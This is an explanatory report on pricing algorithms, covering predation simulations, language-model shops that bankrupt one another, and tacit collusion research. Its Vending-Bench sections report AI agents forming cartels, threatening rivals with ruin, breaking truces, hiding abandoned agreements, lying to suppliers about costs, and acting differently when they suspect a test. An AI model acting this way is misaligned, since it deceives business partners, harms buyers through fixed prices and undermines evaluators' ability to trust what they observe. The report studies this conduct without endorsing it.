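|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.16 | 0.42 | gone | none |
| 4 | 1.81 | 1.16 | 0.42 | gone | none |

Cutting their prices further would not have saved the rivals. Even if they had charged 0.80 from the start, earning nothing, their demand would have fallen to 0.92, then 0.83, then 0.75, and they would have had to leave one period later.

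The lower-cost firm makes a profit on every unit it sells, even during the price war. The algorithms also learned to exclude rivals without pricing below cost, because the model rules out such prices. A legal test that requires prices below the excluding firm's own cost would therefore not detect any of the exclusion in these experiments.

When Vanguard Airlines began flying between Kansas City and Dallas in the 1990s, American Airlines cut its fares by more than 25% to match Vanguard's and added flights. After Vanguard gave up the route, American raised its fares and reduced its flights. A trial court found that American's prices had stayed above its variable cost. Edlin argues that an incumbent with an advantage over its rival can drive the rival out while maximising only its short-run profit. Pricing software that doesn't account for future profit could therefore do the same.

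In the simulated market, however, foresight matters, at least when the cheap firm's cost is 0.51. If all three firms set prices to maximize only their current-period profit, the cheap firm would start by charging about 0.76 and its rivals 0.90. The rivals' demand would then level off at about 0.90, and no firm would leave the market.

### How much of the low pricing is predatory?

Winning customers early is valuable in this market even if no rival ever leaves, because customers are slow to switch back. To separate this ordinary competition from predation, Pieroth and colleagues compared each firm's profits with those it would earn in equilibrium if no firm could leave. Their measure, the predatory incentive, is

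$$PI = -\sum_{t<\tau}\max(0,\ r_t^{\text{stay}} - r_t) + \sum_{t\ge\tau}\max(0,\ r_t - r_t^{\text{stay}})$$

Here $r_t$ is the firm's profit in period $t$, $r_t^{\text{stay}}$ is its profit in the equilibrium without exits, and $\tau$ is the period in which the first rival exits. The first sum is the profit sacrificed before the exit, and the second is the profit recouped afterwards. If no rival exits, the measure is zero.

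The paper also gives equations for the equilibrium without exits when firms cannot see demand. Solving them for costs of 0.51, 0.8 and 0.8 makes it possible to apply the measure to the hand-worked example, counting period 3 as the first without the rivals:

| Cheap firm | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price if no firm can leave | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Profit if no firm can leave | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
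| Price in the example | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Profit in the example | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The sacrifice is 0.05, all in period 2. The recoupment is 0.25 in period 3 and 0.23 in period 4, so the predatory incentive is about 0.43.

Even when no firm can leave the market, the low-cost firm starts by selling at cost and almost doubles its price by the end. An investigator who saw only these prices might well suspect predation, although the firm could not have driven any rival out. The same competition leaves the rivals' demand at 0.81, barely above their cost, so when they can leave, a small extra sacrifice is enough to drive them out of this market.

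In the experiments, the third firm's predatory incentive was strongly positive under dominance, smaller but still positive in the predation regime, and zero under competition. In the marginalisation regime, the two firms with a cost of 0.8 had positive incentives. The measure does not identify which firm drove a rival out, because a firm that merely survives while another does so also earns more afterwards and can get a positive score.

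The recoupment depends heavily on how the model transfers the departed firms' customers. A single number represents both how many customers a firm has and how much they will pay, so a firm that gains customers can also charge more. In the example, the rivals' remaining customers would have paid at most 0.79, but after the exits they help raise the cheap firm's demand level from 1.43 to 1.81. If their limit had stayed at 0.79, the cheap firm would have done best to ignore them and charge about 0.97, earning 0.21 per period instead of 0.42, and the predatory incentive would have been only about 0.01. A version of the model that tracked the number of customers separately would show how much of the learned predation remains.

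### When exclusion raises welfare

In some of the experiments, total welfare (buyers' gains plus firms' profits) was higher with exits than in the equilibrium without them. Pieroth and colleagues attribute this to two things: prices are low during the fight, with little time in four periods to charge high ones afterwards, and the firms that leave are often less efficient, so production moves to a lower-cost producer. Buyers benefited most just past the cost levels at which exits began, where driving a rival out took the deepest price cuts. As the cost gap widened, smaller cuts were enough and buyers gained less.

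The size of these welfare gains is uncertain. The paper calculates the buyers' gain as $(D-p)^2$ for each firm. The usual figure is half that, because only the buyer willing to pay the most gains the full $D-p$, and the last buyer gains almost nothing. Welfare would still sometimes rise if the buyers' gain were halved, since exits also raised total profits. But the rule for reassigning customers inflates both the buyers' gain and profits after an exit.

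The efficiency explanation also has limits. In the predation regime the two rivals have identical costs, yet only one leaves, so the firm driven out is no less efficient than one of the survivors. All three firms are also in the market from the start, so the setup leaves out Edlin's concern that a firm that expects to be driven out will not enter. Buyers then pay the incumbent's high price throughout, without even a temporary period of low prices.

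### How far the result answers the sceptics

The experiments show that algorithms can find predation when it is profitable, but the model removes most of the obstacles that McGee described. A rival cannot close temporarily and return, nobody can buy its plant, and no new seller can enter. The predator also has lower costs, a case McGee set aside because he classed a firm with a large enough cost advantage as a natural monopoly. Letting firms re-enter at a cost would be the most informative change to the model, and would also test the complaint in *Predatory Pricing and Recoupment* that judges wrongly assume entry is easy.

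The market lasts only four periods, and every firm knows when it will end. The researchers stopped at four because their method of checking for equilibrium becomes much slower with each added period. A longer market would give a predator more time to recoup its losses, but would also give rivals more to gain by holding out.

Training would be hard to reproduce in a real market. Each run simulated 20 million four-period markets, which took about ten minutes on one graphics card with the slower method. A real seller would again need a simulator, this time one that realistically models its rivals' responses. In self-play the rivals learn in the same simulator, but real competitors may hold out longer or give up sooner than these simulated rivals.

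*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) directly tested whether foresight affected the markups a language model learned to set by playing against itself. When future profits counted, the model charged 0.50 above cost almost every time and earned 1.05 times the competitive profit. When only current profits counted, it charged 0.47 above cost on average and earned the competitive profit. The experiment did not measure exits. Repeating the comparison in a market that firms can leave would show how often a learning seller needs foresight to drive out a rival.

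## Do sellers run by language models price each other out of the market?

Sellers run by language models can price each other out of the market. In the "Crash" experiment of *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin had language models run five competing shops for a simulated year. With two of the three models, most of the shops went bankrupt, and prices ended at more than three times the cost of the goods. This looks like predation, though ordinary competition could also have bankrupted the shops. In experiments by the testing company Andon Labs, models running rival vending machines undercut one another and formed cartels, and some tried to gain control of a rival's supplies.

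### Five shops selling the same product

Each shop in the Crash starts with 500 in cash and buys its stock for 1 per unit. Every day it pays 2 in overheads and a tax of 5% on its cash. About 30 buyers arrive, look at a few shops at random and buy from the cheapest. A shop whose cash falls below zero leaves permanently.

The model running a shop sees its cash and stock, a sample of the previous day's prices, and its own results for the last three days. It writes out its reasoning, then sets a price and orders stock. The same model ran all five shops, and Karten and colleagues repeated each setting three times, which gives 15 shops per setting. When each buyer compared three shops, the results were:

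| Model running the shops | Shops that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% (13 of 15) | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% (10 of 15) | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 1.94 |

Only two Gemini sellers survived across three runs, so at least one of its markets lost every seller. Sonnet's shops kept prices steady but had thin margins. With six buyers a day, such a shop would earn 6 × 0.94 − 2 = 3.64 before the tax. A lone survivor that served all 30 buyers at 3.42 would earn about 70.

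The market was the same for all three models, so Karten and colleagues attribute the differences partly to how each model sets prices. With only three runs per model, the contrast between Sonnet and the other two is more reliable than the gap between Gemini and GPT.

### Why comparing more shops made collapse likelier

As in the economy simulated by Brusatin and colleagues, undercutting wins more customers when buyers look at more shops. If the five shops in the Crash all charge slightly different prices, they can expect to sell these quantities each day:

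| Shops each buyer compares | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When buyers look at three shops, the two with the highest prices sell nothing until they cut them. A shop that neither buys nor sells runs out of money in 51 days if the tax comes out of its cash every day, as the paper's profit formula implies.

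Each time a shop fails, competition among the rest can then intensify. If a market has five shops and each buyer compares three, every buyer misses two. Once two shops have failed, every buyer sees all the remaining prices, and the cheapest shop gets all the sales.

### Instructions and training to hold prices

Karten and colleagues gave some shops the role of a "Stabilizing Firm". They prompted the model running these shops never to sell below its unit cost plus overheads, not to follow rivals' price cuts, and to order only what it expected to sell. The model also reviewed its most successful days.

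When buyers compared three shops, giving all five Gemini shops the stabilising role cut bankruptcies from 13 of 15 to 1 of 15. When only three of the five had the role, more than 80% still went bankrupt. GPT shops went bankrupt more often when three had the role (over 80%) than when none did (67%), although the paper describes the role as reducing bankruptcies for every model.

With every model, more than 65% of the shops failed when buyers compared all five, even if all five had the stabilising role. The instruction keeps a shop from selling at a loss, but a shop that holds its price at 2.00 while another charges 1.95 sells nothing. Because the prompt covers ordering as well as pricing, some of the improvement in easier markets may have come from shops buying less stock.

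Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to play the stabilising role, using a policy-gradient method and a reward based on both profit and the market's health. Over 27 rounds of training, the share of shops that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near 2.00. Among rivals without the role, the share that survived rose from 0% to 68%, which the researchers attribute to the trained shops' steady prices.

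These gains are hard to compare with the main experiment, because the training markets lasted only 32 days, and a shop with 500 in cash could survive that long by doing nothing. The rivals' starting figure is also doubtful. The training programme gave all five shops the stabilising role while survival was below 60%, so there may have been no rivals to count at first.

A price of 2.00 is much better for buyers than the 3.42 that Gemini's survivors charged, but it is still twice the unit cost. Karten and colleagues treat this price as a success because the shops survive. A competition authority might instead ask whether the shops were keeping prices up together. Language models have done this in other experiments without being told to stabilise a market.

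### Predation, or a price war with one survivor?

When buyers compare three shops, the competitive price in the Crash is 1, equal to the unit cost. If all five shops charged the same higher price, any one of them could cut its price by a cent and expect to sell 18 units instead of 6. But at a price of 1 every shop loses 2 a day to overheads, so the five cannot all survive. Ordinary undercutting could therefore bankrupt most of them and leave the last one free to charge a high price, even if no shop planned it.

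Some shops failed for reasons other than losing customers to a cheaper rival. When buyers looked at only one shop and three of the five shops had the stabilising role, two or three of the 15 shops still went bankrupt with each model. They may have charged too little for no benefit, or ordered stock they could not sell.

Planning a predatory campaign would also have been difficult. The model running a shop has no information about how much cash rivals have, so it cannot predict whether the shop would outlast them. Its three-day history includes past prices and sales but not the reasoning behind them, so it would have to work out the same plan again every day. A simpler rule, such as "price low while there are rivals and high when there are none", needs no memory, and the results do not rule out that shops followed one.

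Such a rule could be profitable. If a shop that joins a price war has the same 2 in 15 chance of surviving as a Gemini shop, its expected profit after the war is about 9 a day, more than twice the 3.64 it would earn at Sonnet's steady price. With no new entrants, the survivor could also keep its monopoly for the rest of the year. Predation therefore cannot be dismissed here on the ground that recoupment was impossible.

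The shops' prices could help settle the question. If all four rivals charge 1.50, a price of 1.49 brings in 18 expected sales and a profit of 6.82. A below-cost price of 0.95 brings in the same 18 sales but loses 2.90, so it would sacrifice 9.72 in profit that day without attracting more customers.

Even that sacrifice could have an innocent explanation. The shops set their prices at the same time, so a model may cut deeply because it predicts that its rivals will cut too. It may also be clearing stock or making a mistake. For example, Anthropic staff goaded a version of Claude that ran an office shop into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

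The models write out their reasoning before each decision, so an investigator could look for a passage that connects a low price to a rival's exit and a later price rise. Such a passage would be strong evidence of a plan, but the model might have chosen the same price without it.

Researchers could check this by comparing prices with and without the possibility of exit, as they could for the Q-learning firms, but a language model would not need retraining. They could give it the same day from the middle of a price war many times, telling it in half the trials that bankrupt shops leave for good and in the other half that their owners will refinance them. They could also vary the number of days left, since a predator has no reason to sacrifice profit on the last day.

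### Price wars between vending machines

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and scores it on its bank balance after a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored only on its own balance.

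Driving a rival out is much harder here than in the Crash. A machine costs $2 a day, and the simulation removes a model only after it has failed to pay for more than ten days in a row. A rival that bought and sold nothing could pay this cost for 250 days, which would leave a predator less than four months to recoup its losses.

Competition did reduce earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives each model's average final balance alone and in four Arena games:

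| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

On average, all three finished far above their starting balance, so they took profit from one another without the mass bankruptcies of the Crash.

Some models threatened rivals with ruin to keep prices up. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 joined a price-fixing deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It frequently threatened a price war against sellers that undercut the agreed price. In one message it said that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". This threat uses the long-purse argument to enforce a cartel. If Opus 4.8 had carried it out at a loss, its low prices could have been predatory even if the rival had stayed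 in business.

Other models devised ways to control a competitor without cutting prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 later offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

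A seller that also supplies its rival could squeeze the rival's profit margin without selling anything below cost. Suppose it buys drinks for $1.50, sells them to the rival for $2.00 and charges $2.10 at its own machine. If the rival matches that price, it earns at most 10 cents a bottle, while the seller earns 60 cents on each bottle from its own machine and 50 cents on each one it supplies. The seller has this power only until the rival finds another supplier, so an investigator would need to know how easily the rival could switch.

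### Cartels and broken truces

In one round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed to Opus 5 and Kimi K3 that none of the three sell drinks for less than $2.15. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle. After the other two agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

Buyers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so cutting the price by one cent could nearly triple Sol's profit. If the three machines shared 30 sales equally at $2.15, each would earn $6.50. By charging $2.14 and making all 30 sales, Sol could earn $19.20. The cut broke a promise, but Sol did not sacrifice profit, because its price was still 64 cents above cost.

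Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) says that Opus complained to Sol but did not report Sol, and called the move competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus then matched Sol's price of $2.14, Sol asked the simulation's "management" to punish Opus.

Andon Labs recorded 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. These counts do not show how likely each model was to break a given agreement, because a model that makes more agreements has more chances to break one. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. After abandoning an agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 did not tell Kimi for a week, during which Kimi faced low prices from both competitors.

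In five games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished behind both of the other models.

The models' behaviour had changed by September. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, and Andon Labs found no collusion by GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Each round had different competitors, so a model's record depends partly on who was there to make or accept offers. Opus 5.5's repeated refusals are therefore better evidence of a change than the absence of cartels alone would be.

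All three September models still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5, for instance, was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. In a competitive market, savings like this would let a seller undercut honest rivals while still pricing above its own costs, so comparing its prices with its costs would not reveal the deception.

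### What the models were told, and what they knew

The Vending-Bench prompt defines bank balance as the sole measure of a model's performance. A company that gave a manager the same target would still expect the manager to obey the law. In the round with Opus 5, "management" replied to every complaint that it might or might not act, and it never did, so breaking the rules carried no penalty.

Punishment might have changed the outcome. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude on the grounds that it was risky and probably against the rules. On another occasion it noted that competitors could report unfair behaviour, but decided that the simulation allowed price coordination and went ahead. A version of the Arena with an authority that investigated complaints and imposed fines would show whether fines deter models that collude for profit.

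The small number of runs also limits comparisons between models. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

Many of the models recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes how it refused by email to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

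A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, recalled details of the benchmark from a paper about it, including that every product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible traps. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th. In this benchmark the model runs a vending machine alone, so the result does not show how Fable 5.2 would treat a competitor.

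Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invited cheating, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed. A model that treats the Arena as a game might therefore be more ruthless there than in a real shop, while one that thinks somebody is judging its conduct might be more restrained.

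## How do pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement?

Pricing algorithms can keep prices high without an agreement in at least three ways. Two sellers' algorithms may each learn to match the other's price cuts with their own, which makes undercutting unprofitable. One seller may let learning software set its prices while a rival chooses prices that lead the software to charge more. Or one seller may reprice so quickly that a slower rival earns most by keeping its own price high. None of these methods requires sellers to exchange messages, as language models running vending machines did to set up their cartels.

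### Answering a price cut with a price cut

In the duopoly used earlier, both sellers earn 8.25 per period at a price of 5.50. A seller that undercuts to 4.50 earns 10.75 for one period, a gain of 2.50. If both sellers then charge the competitive price of 4, each earns 6.00 per period, which is 2.25 less than at 5.50. At a discount factor of 0.95, the undercutter loses 2.14 from one such period and 4.17 from two. Two periods of low prices are therefore enough to make undercutting unprofitable, provided that high prices return only if nobody undercuts again.

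In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether software could learn by trial and error to keep prices high without an agreement. Q-learning algorithms set the prices for two sellers in a market where each unit cost 1 to make. They could choose among 15 prices from about 1.43 to 1.97, a range that included the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.92. Each algorithm observed only the two prices charged in the previous period. Its table therefore had 225 rows, one for each possible pair of those prices, and 15 entries per row, one for each price it could charge next, for a total of 3,375 entries.

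The sellers explored at random, less and less often, until neither had changed its policy for 100,000 periods. With middling settings this took about 850,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues then measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

Here $\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi_N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi_M$ the profit at the monopoly price. The profit gain $\Delta$ averaged 85% over 1,000 runs with the paper's preferred settings.

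To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. In a run where both had settled at 1.78, the market's formulas give each seller a profit of 0.323 per period. The most profitable cut, to about 1.60, raises the undercutter's profit to 0.355. In the next period, the other seller typically cut its price to about 1.54, and the undercutter charged only slightly more. At 1.54 each earns about 0.250, so the undercutter loses more than twice what it gained. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

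The sellers also behaved much more competitively when future profits counted for little, which made punishment a weak deterrent. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, although it rose a little at still lower values. Adding competitors also reduced the gain, but only to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The gain fell below 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random.

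### Strategy or unfinished learning?

Economists have since disputed whether the software learned a strategy or just failed to learn that it could do better. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that short-sighted algorithms priced competitively if they updated their estimates for every price they might have charged, not just the one they did. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that algorithms updating their estimate for one price at a time do learn genuinely collusive strategies if they explore at random.

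Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested whether prices stay high because sellers punish undercutting. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same market and then switched learning off. The original pattern reappeared, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the sellers reacted in much the same way when one of them raised its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded to the increase by cutting its own price, which does nothing to discourage undercutting, and both prices then returned to their earlier levels.

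Once learning stops, the two sellers' last prices determine their next ones, so each pair of sellers moves along fixed paths among the 225 possible price combinations. In 89% of pairs, every path led to the same resting point, so prices returned to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues saw the same in 92% of their runs and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. They also argued that if prices were merely drifting back to the resting point, a seller would not respond to a small price cut with a larger one, as their sellers did. That argument is weaker if the paths back run through low prices whatever the disturbance was. Still, the detour through low prices makes a one-period cut unprofitable, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that it discourages such simple deviations.

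A seller that knew its partner's whole table could still have earned 17.5% more on average by planning a longer series of price changes. The gain was 10.4% for five pairs that the researchers trained until their policies settled, as in the original experiment. Calvano and colleagues had reported that their sellers missed only 0.2% of the profit available. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier test changed one price at a time and assumed that the seller would then return to its usual policy. The original description supports them, because it involves solving linear equations, and the equations are linear only if the seller's later choices are fixed.

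The sellers had also adapted to the particular partner they trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. Prices averaged 0.67 when sellers stayed with their training partners and 0.13 when they were paired with sellers from different training runs. In another test, each seller faced an opponent that kept its price high until the seller undercut it, then priced competitively for good. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut this opponent and lost its cooperation.

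These tests cast doubt on the claim that a threat protects the high prices from a rival able to work out its best plan, but not on the high prices themselves. No such rival appears in the simulation, because both sellers stop experimenting before they discover what they could gain. A firm that replaced or retrained its pricing software might therefore disrupt the high prices unintentionally, though they could also come back. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their sellers and let them keep learning, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

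### Newer learning methods

If sellers change their prices once an hour, 850,000 periods last 97 years. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) cut this to 50,000 periods, or about six years, by using neural networks in the same market. Q-learning updates one entry of its table at a time, so an update for a price of 1.60 leaves its estimates for 1.55 and 1.65 unchanged. A neural network adjusts its estimates for nearby prices as well. Frick's method, soft actor-critic, also learns where it still needs to experiment.

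The faster sellers colluded less, with an average profit gain of about 30%, compared with 85% for Q-learning. Even the 30% may overstate collusion, because the lowest price allowed was only slightly below the competitive one. In such a market, almost any unsystematic pricing produces prices that look high. Frick puts the profit gain from choosing prices uniformly at random across the allowed range at 40%.

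The sellers' responses to each other are therefore more informative than the average price. Frick forced one seller at a time to undercut the other for one period, and in 36% of these tests the cut was unprofitable. In those cases the other seller cut its price for a period, and then both prices rose gradually. When undercutting was profitable, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a percent or less. A real firm might not notice such a small gain, so weak punishment could be enough to keep prices up for some time.

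*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared Q-learning with two newer methods that use neural networks, in three kinds of market. The newer methods generally settled near the competitive price, and prices fell further when the two sellers used different methods. When a seller using a newer method faced an already trained Q-learning seller, it soon earned more than its rival. This fits the finding that trained Q-learning sellers leave profit for others to take.

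The two studies disagree about proximal policy optimisation, a method both tried. Deng and colleagues found that it produced competitive prices. In Frick's market it reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what the rival did. A seller like that is easy to undercut, so its high prices would last only until a rival noticed. Knowing which learning method a seller uses is evidently not enough to predict its prices.

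### Language models that fear price wars

A language model can keep prices high without hundreds of thousands of periods of practice, because its general training has already exposed it to ideas about competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They instructed each model to maximise long-run profit, without hinting that it should collude, avoid price wars or retaliate. Each model saw everyone's past prices and its own sales, but not the demand formula. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

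Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on profits. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price would sell more units. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but profits came close to the monopoly level with the first.

Models with the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an earlier point, replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage from another run that recommended avoiding a price war, and let the model continue. It then charged substantially more. Because the rest of the situation was unchanged, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between the written reasoning and prices. Price wars were also a real risk, since the models tended to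 answer a rival's low price with several periods of low prices of their own.

The high prices set by language models are fragile in other ways too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran pricing experiments with the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how much the sellers had in common. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

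| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Patient model and a Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient model and a Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
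| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the punishment explanation. A short-sighted seller ignores the cost of a future price war, and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot tell when to start one. The large increase with three sellers doesn't fit the simple idea that every extra competitor lowers prices, although those three took longer to settle. A difference in size between the models did not weaken coordination, as the larger model set the price level and the smaller one followed.

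The evidence is mixed on whether buyers are protected from high prices when sellers use different kinds of pricing software. Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived when the sellers used different pricing agents, but Keppo and colleagues found that they mostly disappeared when a language model competed against a Q-learning algorithm. The result probably depends on how different the agents are, and neither experiment covers the variety of software in a real market.

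### High prices without a threat

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that two sellers can reach high prices even if neither ever threatens the other. Banning pricing software that retaliates would therefore not be enough to prevent high prices.

In one model, a seller first commits to a no-regret learning algorithm. Over a long run, such an algorithm earns on average at least as much as the seller would have earned by always charging the best single price against the rival's actual prices. This is a natural standard for a learning seller, and many common methods meet it. The second seller then looks for a pricing policy that earns well against the first.

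Suppose the product costs nothing to make, and one buyer per period will pay up to 1 and chooses the cheaper seller. Two no-regret learners of a common type would compete the price down almost to zero. But suppose seller B tosses a coin each period and charges 1.00 for heads and 0.49 for tails. Seller A's software gradually learns how its own prices perform:

| A's price | How often A sells | A's average profit |
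|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | half the time | 0.495 |
| 0.70 | half the time | 0.350 |
| 0.48 | always | 0.480 |
| 0.20 | always | 0.200 |

A settles on 0.99. The buyer then pays 0.99 after heads and 0.49 after tails, an average of 0.74. B never sells at 1.00, but charging it half the time makes a high price worthwhile for A. B earns 0.245 per period. It could earn about 0.37 by drawing its price from a wider range instead of using only two prices.

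Seller B's prices don't depend on what seller A does, so they contain no threat. A also earns far more than it would in a price war, so it isn't being exploited. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that both sellers receive at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue whenever B earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The fraction they could prove is small, but their numerical tests suggest that prices reach at least about 74% of the monopoly price.

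Some researchers have proposed a stricter standard for calling an algorithm competitive. The algorithm must not have been able to earn more by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Prices become competitive when both sellers' algorithms meet this standard. But if only one does, the other seller can choose a fixed mixture of prices that leads to near-monopoly prices and leaves neither seller with a reason to switch algorithms. A regulator therefore could not tell what prices to expect by checking only one seller's algorithm.

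The result assumes that buyers purchase the same total amount whatever the price, which makes high prices unusually attractive to sellers. It also assumes that A never replaces its algorithm after seeing how B behaves.

Sellers can reach high prices even without observing their rivals. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies software that uses only its own past choices and profits. Suppose the sellers in the earlier duopoly choose between 5.50 and 4.00. A seller that charges 4.00 while its rival charges 5.50 earns 10.50. But two identical programs that use no randomness always choose the same price at the same time, so neither ever earns 10.50. Each earns 8.25 when both charge 5.50 but only 6.00 when both charge 4.00, so both settle on 5.50.

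Douglas and colleagues proved that a broad class of programs without randomness always ends up at the high price, while programs that keep experimenting at random never stay there in the long run. If the randomness fades over time, either outcome is possible. A little randomness, such as random tie-breaking, may not bring prices down.

### One fast seller and a slower rival

A seller can also unilaterally raise a rival's price by committing to quickly undercut any low price the rival sets. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, call this coercion. In their model, the rival cares only about its current profit, which would make ordinary tacit collusion impossible.

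Seller B can change its price once per period. Seller A's software starts each period at a price $\rho$, detects B's price $p_B$, and switches to a price $\sigma(p_B)$ given by a fixed rule. The speed parameter $\alpha$ is the share of the period during which A charges $\sigma(p_B)$. If B reprices every hour and A can respond after 15 minutes, $\alpha$ is 3/4. At $\alpha = 0$ the sellers set their prices simultaneously, and at $\alpha = 1$ A responds instantly.

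The commitment parameter measures how far A is bound by its own rule. At the start of each period, A must keep its existing rule with probability $\gamma$ and may rewrite it otherwise. If $\beta$ is A's discount factor, the product $\beta\gamma$ is close to 1 for a patient firm that rarely reprograms its software.

B chooses the price that maximises its profit over the whole period, including the part after A has responded:

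$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_B(p_B,\rho) + \alpha\,\pi_B(p_B,\sigma(p_B))$$

In Brown and MacKay's numerical example, production costs nothing and each seller sells $1 - 0.75p + 0.5r$ units at a price of $p$ when its rival charges $r$. A seller's most profitable price is $(2+r)/3$, so the competitive price is 1. If the sellers colluded perfectly, both would charge 2. The last column of the table gives consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they pay, calculated from the standard utility function that produces this demand.

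| Case | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (no speed advantage or commitment) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| A has full commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 2.11 |
| A has full speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 2.11 |
| A has both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Perfect collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

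Speed or commitment alone raises prices only modestly, but the two together have a large effect. Brown and MacKay analysed the case of speed without lasting commitment in a 2023 paper.

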